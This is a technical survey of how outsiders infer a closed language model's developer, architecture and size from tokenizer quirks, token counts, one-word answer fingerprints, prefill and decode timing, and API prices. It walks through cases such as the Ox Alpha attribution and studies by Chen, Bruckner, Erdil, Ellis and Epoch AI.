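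The post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that GPT-5, a closed model, answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people" when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". All of OpenAI's models since GPT-4o, including the open-weight gpt-oss, have used the same tokenizer, so gpt-oss's weights helped locate a token that GPT-5 also mishandled.

An unknown model that fails to repeat several of these strings probably uses the same tokenizer. If it repeats them correctly, the outsider learns little, because a developer can train a model to handle tokens that another model with the same tokenizer never learned.

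### Which attributions proved right

Users have combined tokenizer evidence with other clues to identify several anonymous models on OpenRouter, with mixed results.

| Model and date | Attributed to | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha, April 2025 | OpenAI | Format of API responses; a translation error | Right |
| Pony Alpha, February 2026 | Zhipu | Token counts | Fits the later release of the GLM-5 series |
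| Hunter Alpha, March 2026 | DeepSeek | The model's description of itself | Wrong: Xiaomi |
| Ox Alpha, August 2026 | Xiaomi | A tokenizer error | Wrong: Zhipu |
| Ox Alpha, August 2026 | Zhipu | Token counts for text and video | Right |

The tokenizer was a minor clue to Quasar Alpha's identity. Kilo's *Quasar Alpha* noted that the model's tool-call IDs matched OpenAI's format. verseaitech's *Unmasking Quasar Alpha Million Token Mystery* added a Chinese translation error that resembled a known bug in OpenAI's tokenizer. OpenRouter later identified the model as an early version of GPT-4.1.

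The theory that Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek relied on its answers when Reuters tested it. According to Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), those answers described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot. But many models can share a cutoff date, and a model may repeat descriptions of other models from its training data.

Ox Alpha is the best-documented case. Constantin (2026) reports in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that it was free to use and that its unnamed provider kept every prompt. 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) describes a user who compared ten models on 11 tokenizer tests. Ox Alpha matched Zhipu's GLM on all 11, and no other developer's model matched on more than four. In one test with numbers, Ox Alpha and GLM each used 29 tokens, while DeepSeek used 98.

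In *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, 李 describes a separate test by the researcher Ben Davis. Ox Alpha's token counts were exactly 75 higher than those of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on all 25 prompts. Its counts for four test videos equaled those of Zhipu's GLM-5V-Turbo, at about 147 tokens per second of video. Davis was "99% certain" that the model belonged to Zhipu's GLM-5 series.

The rival theory, that Xiaomi had developed Ox Alpha, rested on two pieces of evidence: a tokenizer error reportedly matched Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5, and Xiaomi had tested Hunter Alpha in the same way. On August 27, Zhipu said it had developed Ox Alpha (Yicai Global, *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*, 2026). It released the weights as GLM-5.3-Flash (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026).

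The token counts identified the developer and the series but not the exact model. 李 had reported that the evidence pointed to Zhipu's next multimodal flagship, but "Flash" usually means a faster, cheaper version.

### A controlled test

Successful guesses get more attention than failed ones, so these cases are weak evidence of how often the method works. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) measured this on 24 pairs of OpenRouter endpoints. In half of the pairs, both models belonged to the same named family, such as two sizes of Qwen3.

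Chen sent 30 texts to both endpoints in each pair, subtracted one count from the other for each text, and calculated

score = number of texts with the most common difference / number of texts compared

The first set of counts in the earlier example (differences of 7, 7 and 7) scores 1, and the second (7, 6 and 9) scores one-third. Chen repeated the test three times per pair and averaged the scores.

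On the 12 pairs used to develop the method, every same-family pair scored at least 0.79 and every other pair at most 0.53, so Chen set the threshold at 0.725. The former Ox Alpha was in this group, and its counts matched those of GLM 5.2 with a score of 1.

Chen then applied the same threshold to the 12 pairs held back for testing. Only six produced enough data. In the others, the endpoints limited the rate of requests, omitted token counts or refused to serve Chen's account. Of the six usable pairs, four were same-family pairs, and the method found two of them. It correctly rejected the two unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 15% to 85%, and two correct rejections are weak evidence that false matches are rare.

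Both misses involved models with closely related names. Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.54, and dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro scored 0.43, although the undated versions had scored 0.79 in the development group. The developers may have changed the tokenizer, or the endpoints may have wrapped the text in different instructions. Token counts alone cannot separate these causes. A dishonest reseller could also change the counts it reports.

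### What follows from a match or a mismatch

A perfect match is strong evidence that two endpoints use the same tokenizer and wrap requests in a similar way, but developers can share a tokenizer without sharing any weights. The vocabularies of Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo 2 are both based on the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026). A match is therefore more informative when only one developer is known to use that tokenizer.

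A mismatch does not prove separate origins either, since a developer can change tokenizers between versions. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Opus 4.7 was apparently the first Claude model in its line to get a new tokenizer. Anthropic said the same input could take up to about 1.35 times as many tokens as before, and Willison measured 1.46 times as many on one prompt.

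Identifying the tokenizer reveals the vocabulary size if the developer has published the tokenizer. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 32,768 for Mistral Large 2. For an unpublished tokenizer, a reconstruction like *ctok* contains only the tokens found so far, so the real vocabulary may be larger.

The vocabulary size is one dimension of the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, so it matters for the parameter count of small models. In the dense 32-layer design with a width of 4,096 discussed earlier, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 200,019 raises the total from 7.2 to 8.6 billion parameters. Park and colleagues consider the embedding table negligible above 100 billion parameters. Even at a width of 8,192, the two matrices would have 3.3 billion weights with the larger vocabulary.

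This calculation also requires the model's width, but the tokenizer does not reveal width, depth or total size. In Chen's development group, Ministral 3B and Ministral 8B had perfectly matching counts, as did two Gemma 4 models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, although the smaller one is a mixture of experts.

A published vocabulary contains information about the text used to train the tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent pairs first, so a token's position in the vocabulary indicates how common it was in that text. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) used this to estimate individual tokens' shares of the text, with relative errors as low as 3%. The model itself may have been trained on different text.

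### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Token counts depend on a model's tokenizer and the software around the model, but not on its weights, which do affect its answers. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) showed that even one-word answers can help to identify a model.

The method is to prompt a model for things like a random number, a favorite color or a coin flip. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When prompted 30 times for a random number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often and Llama 3.3 returned 53 most often. Bruckner ran ten such tasks on 165 models in four languages, usually 30 times each. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

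Bruckner compared models by measuring the distance between their answer distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

This method is most useful for checking whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the threshold can be set so that the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of true claims and wrongly accepts 7.3% of false ones. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates are 10.6%. Identifying an unknown model's family is harder. The most similar other model belonged to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

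Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 away from an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Two samples from a single model are typically about that close. This strongly suggests a shared origin but does not prove that the weights are identical. Comparing token counts would be an easy further check.

Further training can erase this kind of fingerprint. One NVIDIA model built on Llama 3.3 answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama model. Such training may not change the tokenizer, so token counts might still reveal the link to Llama. One-word answers can also distinguish models that share a tokenizer. Other lineage tests are based on wrong answers that two models have in common.

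The distance also depends on which company serves the model. When two providers served the same model, the median distance was 0.23, and in 10 of 34 cases the distance was greater than for the most similar 5% of unrelated pairs. Some of these providers may have quantized the model or used a different version.

Bruckner left out models that always reason before answering, because hidden reasoning can change which word they choose. This excludes GPT-6 Astra, because customers cannot turn off its reasoning. Including it would require building and testing a separate set of fingerprints for reasoning models.

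## What does response speed say about a model's size and depth?

Token counts can show which developer built a model, but not how large it is. Any customer can measure response time, which is more closely related to size because a larger model takes more work to run. The two stages of answering, prefill and decode, should be analyzed separately because they depend on different properties of the model and usually strain different parts of the hardware. For a long prompt, the time to first token mostly reflects prefill, while the rate at which later tokens arrive reflects decode.

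### How memory limits decode

To write a token, the chips must move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. On most hardware they repeat this for every *pass* through the model, because those circuits have too little storage nearby to keep the weights between passes. Moving the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets an upper limit on speed:

passes per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per pass

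*Memory bandwidth* is the amount of data the chips can read per second. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-center chip, can read 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second. Suppose a closed model writes 60 tokens per second, one per pass, on eight H100s with a combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB per second. Each pass can then read at most 447 gigabytes (GB), or 447 billion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter.

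An outsider has to guess the hardware, the number of bits and the number of tokens per pass. The table shows how much the limit changes with these guesses at a fixed speed of 60 tokens per second.

| Assumed hardware | Bits per weight | Tokens per pass | Data read per pass, at most | Parameters read per pass, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 16 | 1 | 447 GB | 223 billion |
| Eight H100s | 8 | 1 | 447 GB | 447 billion |
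| Eight H100s | 4 | 1 | 447 GB | 893 billion |
| Eight H100s | 8 | 3 | 1,340 GB | 1.3 trillion |
| Eight H100s | 4 | 3 | 1,340 GB | 2.7 trillion |
| One GB200 NVL72 rack | 8 | 1 | 9,600 GB | 9.6 trillion |

The last row uses the bandwidth that Epoch AI lists for NVIDIA's 72-chip rack, 576 TB per second.

Three tokens per pass is a realistic figure for speculative decoding. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the average number of tokens per pass as (1 − a^g) / (1 − a), where g is the number of tokens the small model drafts and a is the chance that the main model accepts each one. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of acceptance, the average is 2.95. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% among Llama models, which would give an average of 2.5 to 3.4 with four drafted tokens.

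Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, so they could not hold the models in the two rows with three tokens per pass. For those rows, memory capacity is the tighter limit, at 640 billion parameters with 8-bit weights or 1.28 trillion with 4-bit weights.

The chips also have to read each customer's KV cache. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that a 100,000-token conversation adds 36 GB of reading per pass, compared with 244 GB for the weights. Seven such conversations in one batch would therefore add more reading than the weights require. An outsider can keep the test prompts short but can't control what other customers in the batch send.

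### How close real systems come to the limit

The limit is most accurate on slow hardware. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a phone with a memory bandwidth of 77 GB per second can run a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters at no more than about 19 tokens per second. Current flagship phones run at about that speed.

Faster chips fall further short of the speed that their memory bandwidth allows. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Josef Chen (2026) timed three open-weight models on four NVIDIA chips, one request at a time. On Qwen-2.5-7B with a short context, the L4, a slow chip, reached 81% of this limit, while the H100 reached 27%. An outsider who assumed that the H100 was running at the limit would have estimated that the model had about 28 billion parameters, when it has 7.6 billion.

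Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the CPU takes to launch each small program on the GPU. Replaying a recorded sequence of launches made the H100 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast. The H100's larger gain supports this explanation, but the H100 still reached only about 34% of the limit, so most of the gap must have other causes. Commercial providers use better-optimized software than this test did, but outsiders don't know how much better it is.

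Software also determines how much speed a provider gains from quantization. Going from 16 to 4 bits should make decoding up to four times as fast. In Chen's tests on the L4, one 4-bit program cut the time per token from 62 to 59 milliseconds, another to 45 and a third to 17. An outsider who knew the number of bits therefore still couldn't reliably infer the model's size from its speed.

### Why a mixture of experts can be as slow as its total size suggests

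A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses few of its weights for any one token, so its decode speed would reflect its active parameters if the provider served one customer at a time. In a batch, however, each customer's token may use different experts, and the chips have to read every expert that any of the tokens uses.

If a model uses 1 in s of its experts for each token, and the choices are random and independent, Erdil gives the share of experts that a batch of b tokens needs as

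1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

The open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so s is 16. Applying the formula to its published dimensions gives the following.

| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts read | Parameters read per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3.4 billion |
| 8 | 40% | 13 billion |
| 32 | 87% | 27 billion |
| 128 | Nearly 100% | 30.5 billion |

The chips read only the active parameters when serving one customer, but nearly the whole model when serving 128. Speculative decoding has a similar effect because the main model checks several tokens in one pass. Real routing is less random than the formula assumes, and some models send every token through shared experts, so batches may need fewer experts than it predicts.

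A test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that inactive weights slow a model down. On one H100, the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B generated 4,618 tokens per second across all requests, while the dense Qwen3-4B generated 12,767. The MoE model was 2.8 times slower despite having slightly fewer active parameters. It also had more than seven times as many total parameters, so neither count alone would have predicted the speed ratio.

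### Erdil's model of serving speed

Erdil's model adds arithmetic and communication between chips to the memory limit. For a dense model on one chip, with short prompts,

time per pass = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

Here N is the parameter count, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic, which takes two operations per weight for each token. On an H100 the two are equal at a batch of about 300. Below that, the provider can add customers without slowing anyone down, so it is hard to infer from speed how many customers share the chip.

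A provider can split the model across more chips so that each reads fewer weights, but the chips must then combine their partial results. Erdil counts four of these exchanges per layer. Each takes at least 6.8 microseconds, plus about 4 to start the next calculation. In a model with 80 layers, these delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per pass. Even with unlimited memory bandwidth, such a model could make no more than about 290 passes per second.

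Depth slows a language model more than width does. In a simplified latency model, the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to depth times width to the power of two-thirds. Halving the number of layers and making each 41% wider would keep the parameter count about the same but reduce the minimum time per token by 37%.

Larger dense models tend to be both deeper and wider. Erdil assumes that depth grows with the fourth root of the parameter count, N, which leads to the rule that speed is proportional to 1/√N. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a dense model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both match the speeds of leading providers on NVIDIA chips in 2024. The rule also fits Google's PaLM models, whose best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Scaling up from the 8-billion-parameter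 model gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the two larger ones.

Inferring size from speed means using the rule in reverse, which squares any error. If a model takes 20% longer to respond than its provider could manage, it looks 44% larger than it is. Providers often choose a lower speed because larger batches on fewer chips cost less per token. Erdil calculated the highest possible speed for several models, along with a compromise between speed and cost that roughly matches the market. The figures below assume speculative decoding and 8-bit weights.

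| Model | Compromise speed (tokens per second) | Batch size | Highest speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 136 | 189 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 58 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 247 | 215 |

DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. It is slightly faster than Llama 3 70B in both columns, although it has almost ten times as many total parameters. The compromise setup uses 54 chips for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for Llama 3 70B. An outsider who sees only the speed cannot tell a large MoE model on many chips from a smaller model on few.

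### Estimating depth from prefill

During prefill, the chips read each weight once for thousands of prompt tokens, so arithmetic takes most of the time. Multiplying by the weight matrices takes time proportional to the prompt's length. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its time grows with the square of the length and eventually dominates. The second phase of NightVision, the method by Ellis and colleagues that first estimates width from single logprobs, relies on this:

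time ≈ β D n² h + α

Here D is the depth, n the prompt length in tokens and h the width. The procedure is as follows:

1. Time open-weight models of known depth and width on prompts of various lengths, and fit β and α.
2. Time the closed model on long prompts, asking for one token of output.
3. Insert the width from the first phase and solve for the depth.
4. Calculate the parameter count from the width, the depth and the vocabulary size.

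For example, suppose a reference model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The closed model has a width of 5,120, and its time rises 1.5 times as steeply with n². Its depth is then 32 × 1.5 × 4,096 / 5,120, or about 38 layers. If the first phase had underestimated the width by 40%, at 3,072, the estimated depth would be 64 layers. The parameter count is less sensitive, because the overestimated depth partly offsets the underestimated width. With the formula for LLaMA-style models and a vocabulary of 100,000, the count would fall by 40%, from 14.1 to 8.5 billion.

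The prompts must be long enough for attention to dominate. Ellis and colleagues use a formula that places this crossover at about 16,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. They timed each model at 24 lengths around its crossover, 100 times each, and discarded half the lengths, mainly short ones, before fitting the line. For Llama-3.1-8B, the timing takes roughly 48 million tokens, or about $48 at $1 per million, a tiny fraction of the cost of the first phase. An outsider would not know the dimensions used in the crossover formula, but trying a wider range of lengths would solve this problem.

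### How accurate the timing phase is

Given an accurate width, the average error for models with more than 3 billion parameters was about 53% for both depth and parameter count. With NightVision's own width estimates, Ellis and colleagues report average errors of 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. A less accurate width should not make the depth estimate more accurate, so the difference may come from averaging over different sets of models.

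Some results were better. Depth was off by about 16% for Qwen2.5-7B and 20% for OLMo-3-7B, and parameter count by 14% and 18%. Granite-3.0-8B was among the worst because it accepts only 4,096 tokens, far short of its crossover. Below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100%, probably because other delays outweigh prefill time in models that small.

The parameter estimates also used information that an outsider would lack. Ellis and colleagues supplied the exact vocabulary size and, where available, each model's true proportions, such as the size of its feed-forward blocks. Without those proportions, the program assumes those of Llama 3 8B.

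That assumption fails for the total size of an MoE model. Attention takes the same time whether a layer has one expert or 128, so the n² term does not depend on the number of experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, even the correct width and depth would give only 3.2 billion parameters with the default proportions. This is about a tenth of the total, though it is close to the 3.4 billion active parameters because the model's 8 active experts are together nearly as large as the assumed feed-forward block.

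Ellis and colleagues needed a different slope for the four Qwen3.5 models they timed, all of which are dense. Most layers in these models use *linear attention*, whose compute grows in proportion to the prompt length instead of its square. According to Epoch AI, only one layer in four uses full attention, so the standard slope would give about 8 layers for a Qwen3.5 model that has 32. OLMo-3-7B also has layers whose attention takes less compute, because it covers only a window of recent tokens, yet its depth estimate was fairly good. Ellis and colleagues do not explain why.

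They also tested whether a slope fitted on one chip works on another. After they corrected for the difference in speed between NVIDIA's H200 and A100, the average error stayed at around 50%. But the correction requires timing other models on the target's hardware, which an outsider could do only if the provider also served suitable comparison models on the same chips.

All the timing tests sent one request at a time to hardware the researchers controlled. Ellis and colleagues state that the timing estimates "have not been tested on MoE deployments or in varied serving environments". Their results include some MoE models, but a commercial provider would spread a large one over many chips and serve many customers at once.

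### Prefill times on commercial APIs

Epoch AI timed several closed models on prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It fitted the time to first token as the sum of a constant, a term proportional to the prompt's length and a term proportional to the length squared. The table gives the coefficients of the last two terms, with length in millions of tokens.

| Model | Linear term (seconds) | Squared term (seconds) |
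|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 |

The squared term is clearly positive for the OpenAI models but indistinguishable from zero for the two Claude models, though the Opus 5 data were too noisy to rule out a substantial one. Epoch AI concludes that the Claude models rely much less on full attention than the OpenAI models do. NightVision's equation would give Claude Sonnet 5 a depth of about zero, so an outsider would have to work out what kind of attention a model uses before applying it.

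The OpenAI figures do not show depth either. On equal hardware, the squared term would reflect depth times width, but the plausible range for GPT-5.6 Sol (9.0 to 13.0) lies entirely within the range for GPT-6 Astra (8.6 to 16.2). Epoch AI found that the squared term was 59% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI may have changed the model's attention or shape, or only the chips and software that run it.

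Each prompt token takes about two operations per active weight, so the linear term depends on the number of active parameters, but it also depends on the hardware. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the term corresponds to about 86,000 tokens per second. Eight H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed could reach that rate with at most 46 billion active parameters. A full GB200 NVL72 rack doing 4-bit arithmetic at half its peak could reach it with 2 trillion. Outsiders don't know which setup is closer to what OpenAI uses.

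Queueing and routing also add noise, and they can only slow a response, so a simple average overestimates the processing time. Epoch AI fitted the curves in three ways, two of which allow for such delays, and all three gave the same shapes. It also started every prompt with the same cached passage of about 2,050 tokens, followed by a unique number to prevent further caching. In early tests on Claude Sonnet 5 at 250,000 tokens, the typical deviation fell from 0.35 to 0.11 seconds with this method, perhaps because more of the requests went to the same servers.

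A constant network delay is easier to handle. It affects the time to first token but not the rate of later tokens, and Ellis and colleagues removed it by subtracting the time for a one-token prompt.

### One model at very different speeds

OpenAI sells the same model at speeds that would imply very different sizes. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a new service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, which is therefore roughly 54 tokens per second. An outsider who assumed eight H100s, 8-bit weights and one token per pass would calculate a memory limit of 500 billion parameters at the standard speed and 36 billion at the fast one.

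Cerebras (2026), which makes the chips for the fast version, says that both versions have the same architecture, weights and precision and that only the hardware differs. Each of its chips is an entire silicon wafer with 44 GB of memory beside the processors and a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second, over 6,000 times that of an H100. At 750 passes per second, this bandwidth would allow 28 TB of weights, so it doesn't usefully limit the estimate of the model's size. Cerebras also says that the model is too large for one wafer, so the estimate of 36 billion 8-bit parameters looks far too low.

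Anthropic also charges extra for speed. Anthropic says its fast mode runs the same model but generates up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. The gain is mainly in decoding, not in the time to first token, so an outsider who timed both stages would get conflicting impressions of the model's size.

The next table shows how such changes would distort the estimate of an outsider who did not know about them. The first two rows come from Erdil's calculations, and the last two use the companies' maximum figures.

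| Change | Speed-up | Apparent size by the memory limit | Apparent size by the 1/√N rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B from 16-bit to 4-bit weights | 1.5 times | 68% of the original estimate | 46% |
| Speculative decoding for Llama 3.1 405B | 2 times | 49% | 24% |
| Anthropic's fast mode | 2.5 times | 40% | 16% |
| OpenAI's Ultrafast mode | 14 times | 7% | 0.5% |

Speed can also change without any announcement. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that the company routes requests by geography, available capacity, chip type and other factors, so two identical requests may run on different hardware. OpenAI also improved the small model that drafts tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. A customer who noticed faster responses after such an update might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had switched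 to a smaller model.

A provider can make a large model fast by using more or better chips and smaller batches, but this raises the cost of each token. The price may reflect some of that extra cost, which is why Epoch AI's size estimates use price and speed together.

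## How much can be read from prices?

Providers publish their prices, usually in dollars per million tokens, so price is the easiest evidence to collect about a closed model. Converting price into size takes three steps. Subtracting the provider's margin from the price gives the cost of serving a million tokens, and dividing that cost by the hourly cost of a chip gives the chip time. The chip time limits how much arithmetic the provider can do per token, which limits how many weights each token can use.

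Suppose a company charges $2 per million input tokens and half of that is margin. The remaining $1 buys 1,200 seconds on an NVIDIA H200 chip at $3 per hour. At about half its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the chip does 10^15 operations per second. Over 1,200 seconds, that comes to 1.2 trillion operations per token. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token, so the model has about 600 billion active parameters.

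The price is the only number in this calculation that an outsider can look up. Only the margin varies in the table.

| Margin, as a share of the price | Price divided by cost | Cost per million tokens | Implied active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $2.00 | 1.2 trillion |
| 50% | 2 | $1.00 | 600 billion |
| 80% | 5 | $0.40 | 240 billion |
| 90% | 10 | $0.20 | 120 billion |
| 95% | 20 | $0.10 | 60 billion |

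Assuming a margin of 80% instead of 90% doubles the estimated size. The estimate halves if the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed instead of half, and rises by 50% if the company pays $2 per chip-hour instead of $3. Combined with a margin anywhere from 50% to 90%, these modest changes give a range of 60 to 900 billion parameters.

### Input and output prices

The example uses the input price because prefill cost depends mainly on the active parameters. Decode cost depends more on the total parameters, the length of the conversations and the number of customers who share each pass.

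The last of these can outweigh the others. Eight H200s at $3 per hour each cost $24 per hour. If they generate 100 tokens per second for each of 50 customers, they produce 18 million tokens per hour at a cost of $1.33 per million. If only 10 customers use the same model at the same speed per customer, the cost rises to $6.67 per million tokens.

Companies seem to set one of a model's two prices as a simple multiple of the other. This limits an outsider's ability to estimate active parameters from the input price and total parameters from the output price, which would be possible in principle. *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 for input and $10 for output, Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. The output price is exactly five times the input price for all three models, so it adds nothing to a comparison of them. PitchBook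 (2026) gives a ratio of six for OpenAI's Sol and Luna models.

### Epoch AI's 2024 estimates

In December 2024, Epoch AI used output prices and speeds together to estimate the sizes of two leading models of the time, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison covered these models:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | Not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | At most about 55 |
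| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | About 60 |

Epoch AI started from a size of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, a figure that does not appear in OpenAI's report on the model. It then calculated the lowest cost of serving GPT-4, and smaller models of the same design, at each speed on H200s at $3 per hour. Only a model much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably be served at more than 100 tokens per second. After allowing for a markup, Epoch AI judged that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 225 billion parameters, which it rounded to 200 billion.

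Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive, which suggested a larger model. Epoch AI thought that a very well-optimized system might serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed without losing money. But Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic charged a substantial markup, and so inferred that Sonnet had well under 1.8 trillion parameters. Sonnet also slowed only slightly on prompts of 100,000 tokens, and Epoch AI settled on "around 400 billion" parameters.

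Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is uncertain by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion parameters. That range reflects Epoch AI's judgment, not a test on models of known size. The method also assumes that GPT-4o used about the same share of its weights for each token as GPT-4. If OpenAI had switched to a design with many more experts and the same number active, the total could be larger at a similar cost. Neither company has confirmed the estimates, so they remain guesses. They support the more secure conclusion that GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4, since it was so much faster and cheaper.

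### What providers charge for models of known size

Open-weight models can be used to test the link between price and size, because many companies sell access to the same weights. Aaron Scher compared their prices in *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), a short analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The prices are from around the start of 2025 and are calculated for three input tokens per output token.

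| Model | Cheapest provider | Median | Most expensive provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | $0.60 | Not given | $3.00 |

The most expensive provider of the 70-billion-parameter model charged about 14 times as much as the cheapest. It also charged more than three times the lowest price for a model almost six times as large. Speed, reliability and existing corporate contracts may explain part of these price differences, but Scher still found them "deeply confusing".

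Size predicted price much better when Scher looked at a single provider or at the lowest price for each model. At Deep Infra, a low-cost provider, a straight line through the prices explained 90% of the variation. For nine dense models with an average of 8.7 providers each, the lowest price was roughly

price = $0.03 + $0.02 × (parameters / 10 billion)

If competition has pushed the cheapest open-weight providers' prices down to the cost of serving, and OpenAI and Anthropic serve their models no more efficiently than those providers, this formula gives the largest dense model that either company could sell at a given price without a loss. MIRI calculated a maximum of 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o, at $4.38, and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $6.00, which are ten and seven times Epoch AI's estimates. Both methods can be right if OpenAI charged about ten times the cost of the cheapest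 open-weight providers and Anthropic about seven times.

A size estimate based on price can be far too high. From the highest price for Llama 3.1 70B, the formula gives 1.4 trillion parameters, 20 times the true number.

Scher then reversed the calculation to estimate the markup on the original GPT-4. He assumed that it cost as much to serve as a dense model with 950 billion parameters, and compared its price of $37.50 with three price trends. GPT-4's price was 18 times the cost implied by the lowest prices on the market, 4.5 times the cost implied by Together AI's prices, and twice the cost implied by Microsoft Azure's. He concluded that the markup was between 1 and 10 times.

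Size is harder to infer from price for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Scher examined five. Three were priced like a dense model with a parameter count between their active and total counts, and the other two cost more than a dense model with their total count. He concluded that an MoE model's price tends to be closer to that of a dense model of the same total size, but he called the data noisy, and these models had fewer competing providers. So an outsider who doesn't know how sparse a closed model is can't tell which of its two sizes the price reflects.

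A later study, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), found an even weaker link between price and size. It examined open-weight models on AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests among providers, in the last quarter of 2025. Among the large models it compared, price did not consistently rise with total parameters, and models with similar active parameters sold at different prices.

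Li and colleagues also found that most providers of popular models charged within 5% of the developer's official price. Because these providers may have copied the developer, ten nearly identical prices should not be counted as ten independent measurements of cost. Scher, by contrast, found a wide spread of prices for Llama, perhaps because Meta did not sell access to it at the time and so set no official price to copy. Some providers on AI Ping did charge less than the developer. Sending about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests to selected providers cost 38% less than the official price.

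### Regressions applied to closed models

In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti fitted a curve to the prices of models with known sizes and used it to estimate the sizes of closed ones. Their data came from a public list of about 276 models, as of April 20, 2026. They used input prices because they expected reasoning tokens and business decisions to distort output prices more.

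Across all years, the correlation between size and input price was 0.45. It rose from 0.38 for models from 2024 to 0.55 for 2025 and 0.80 for 2026, though the 2026 figure covers less than four months of releases. Premoli and colleagues suggest that prices may be moving closer to the cost of serving, but they warn that the mix of available models also changed.

They fitted a separate power law, price ∝ size^k, for each year. All the exponents k were below one, so a model twice as large costs less than twice as much. Estimating size from price requires inverting the curve, and a small exponent then turns a small difference in price into a large difference in size. The published estimates imply an exponent of about one-half for 2026 and one-third for 2025. Doubling the price therefore multiplies the estimated size by about four using the 2026 curve and about eight using the 2025 one.

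| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.23 to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
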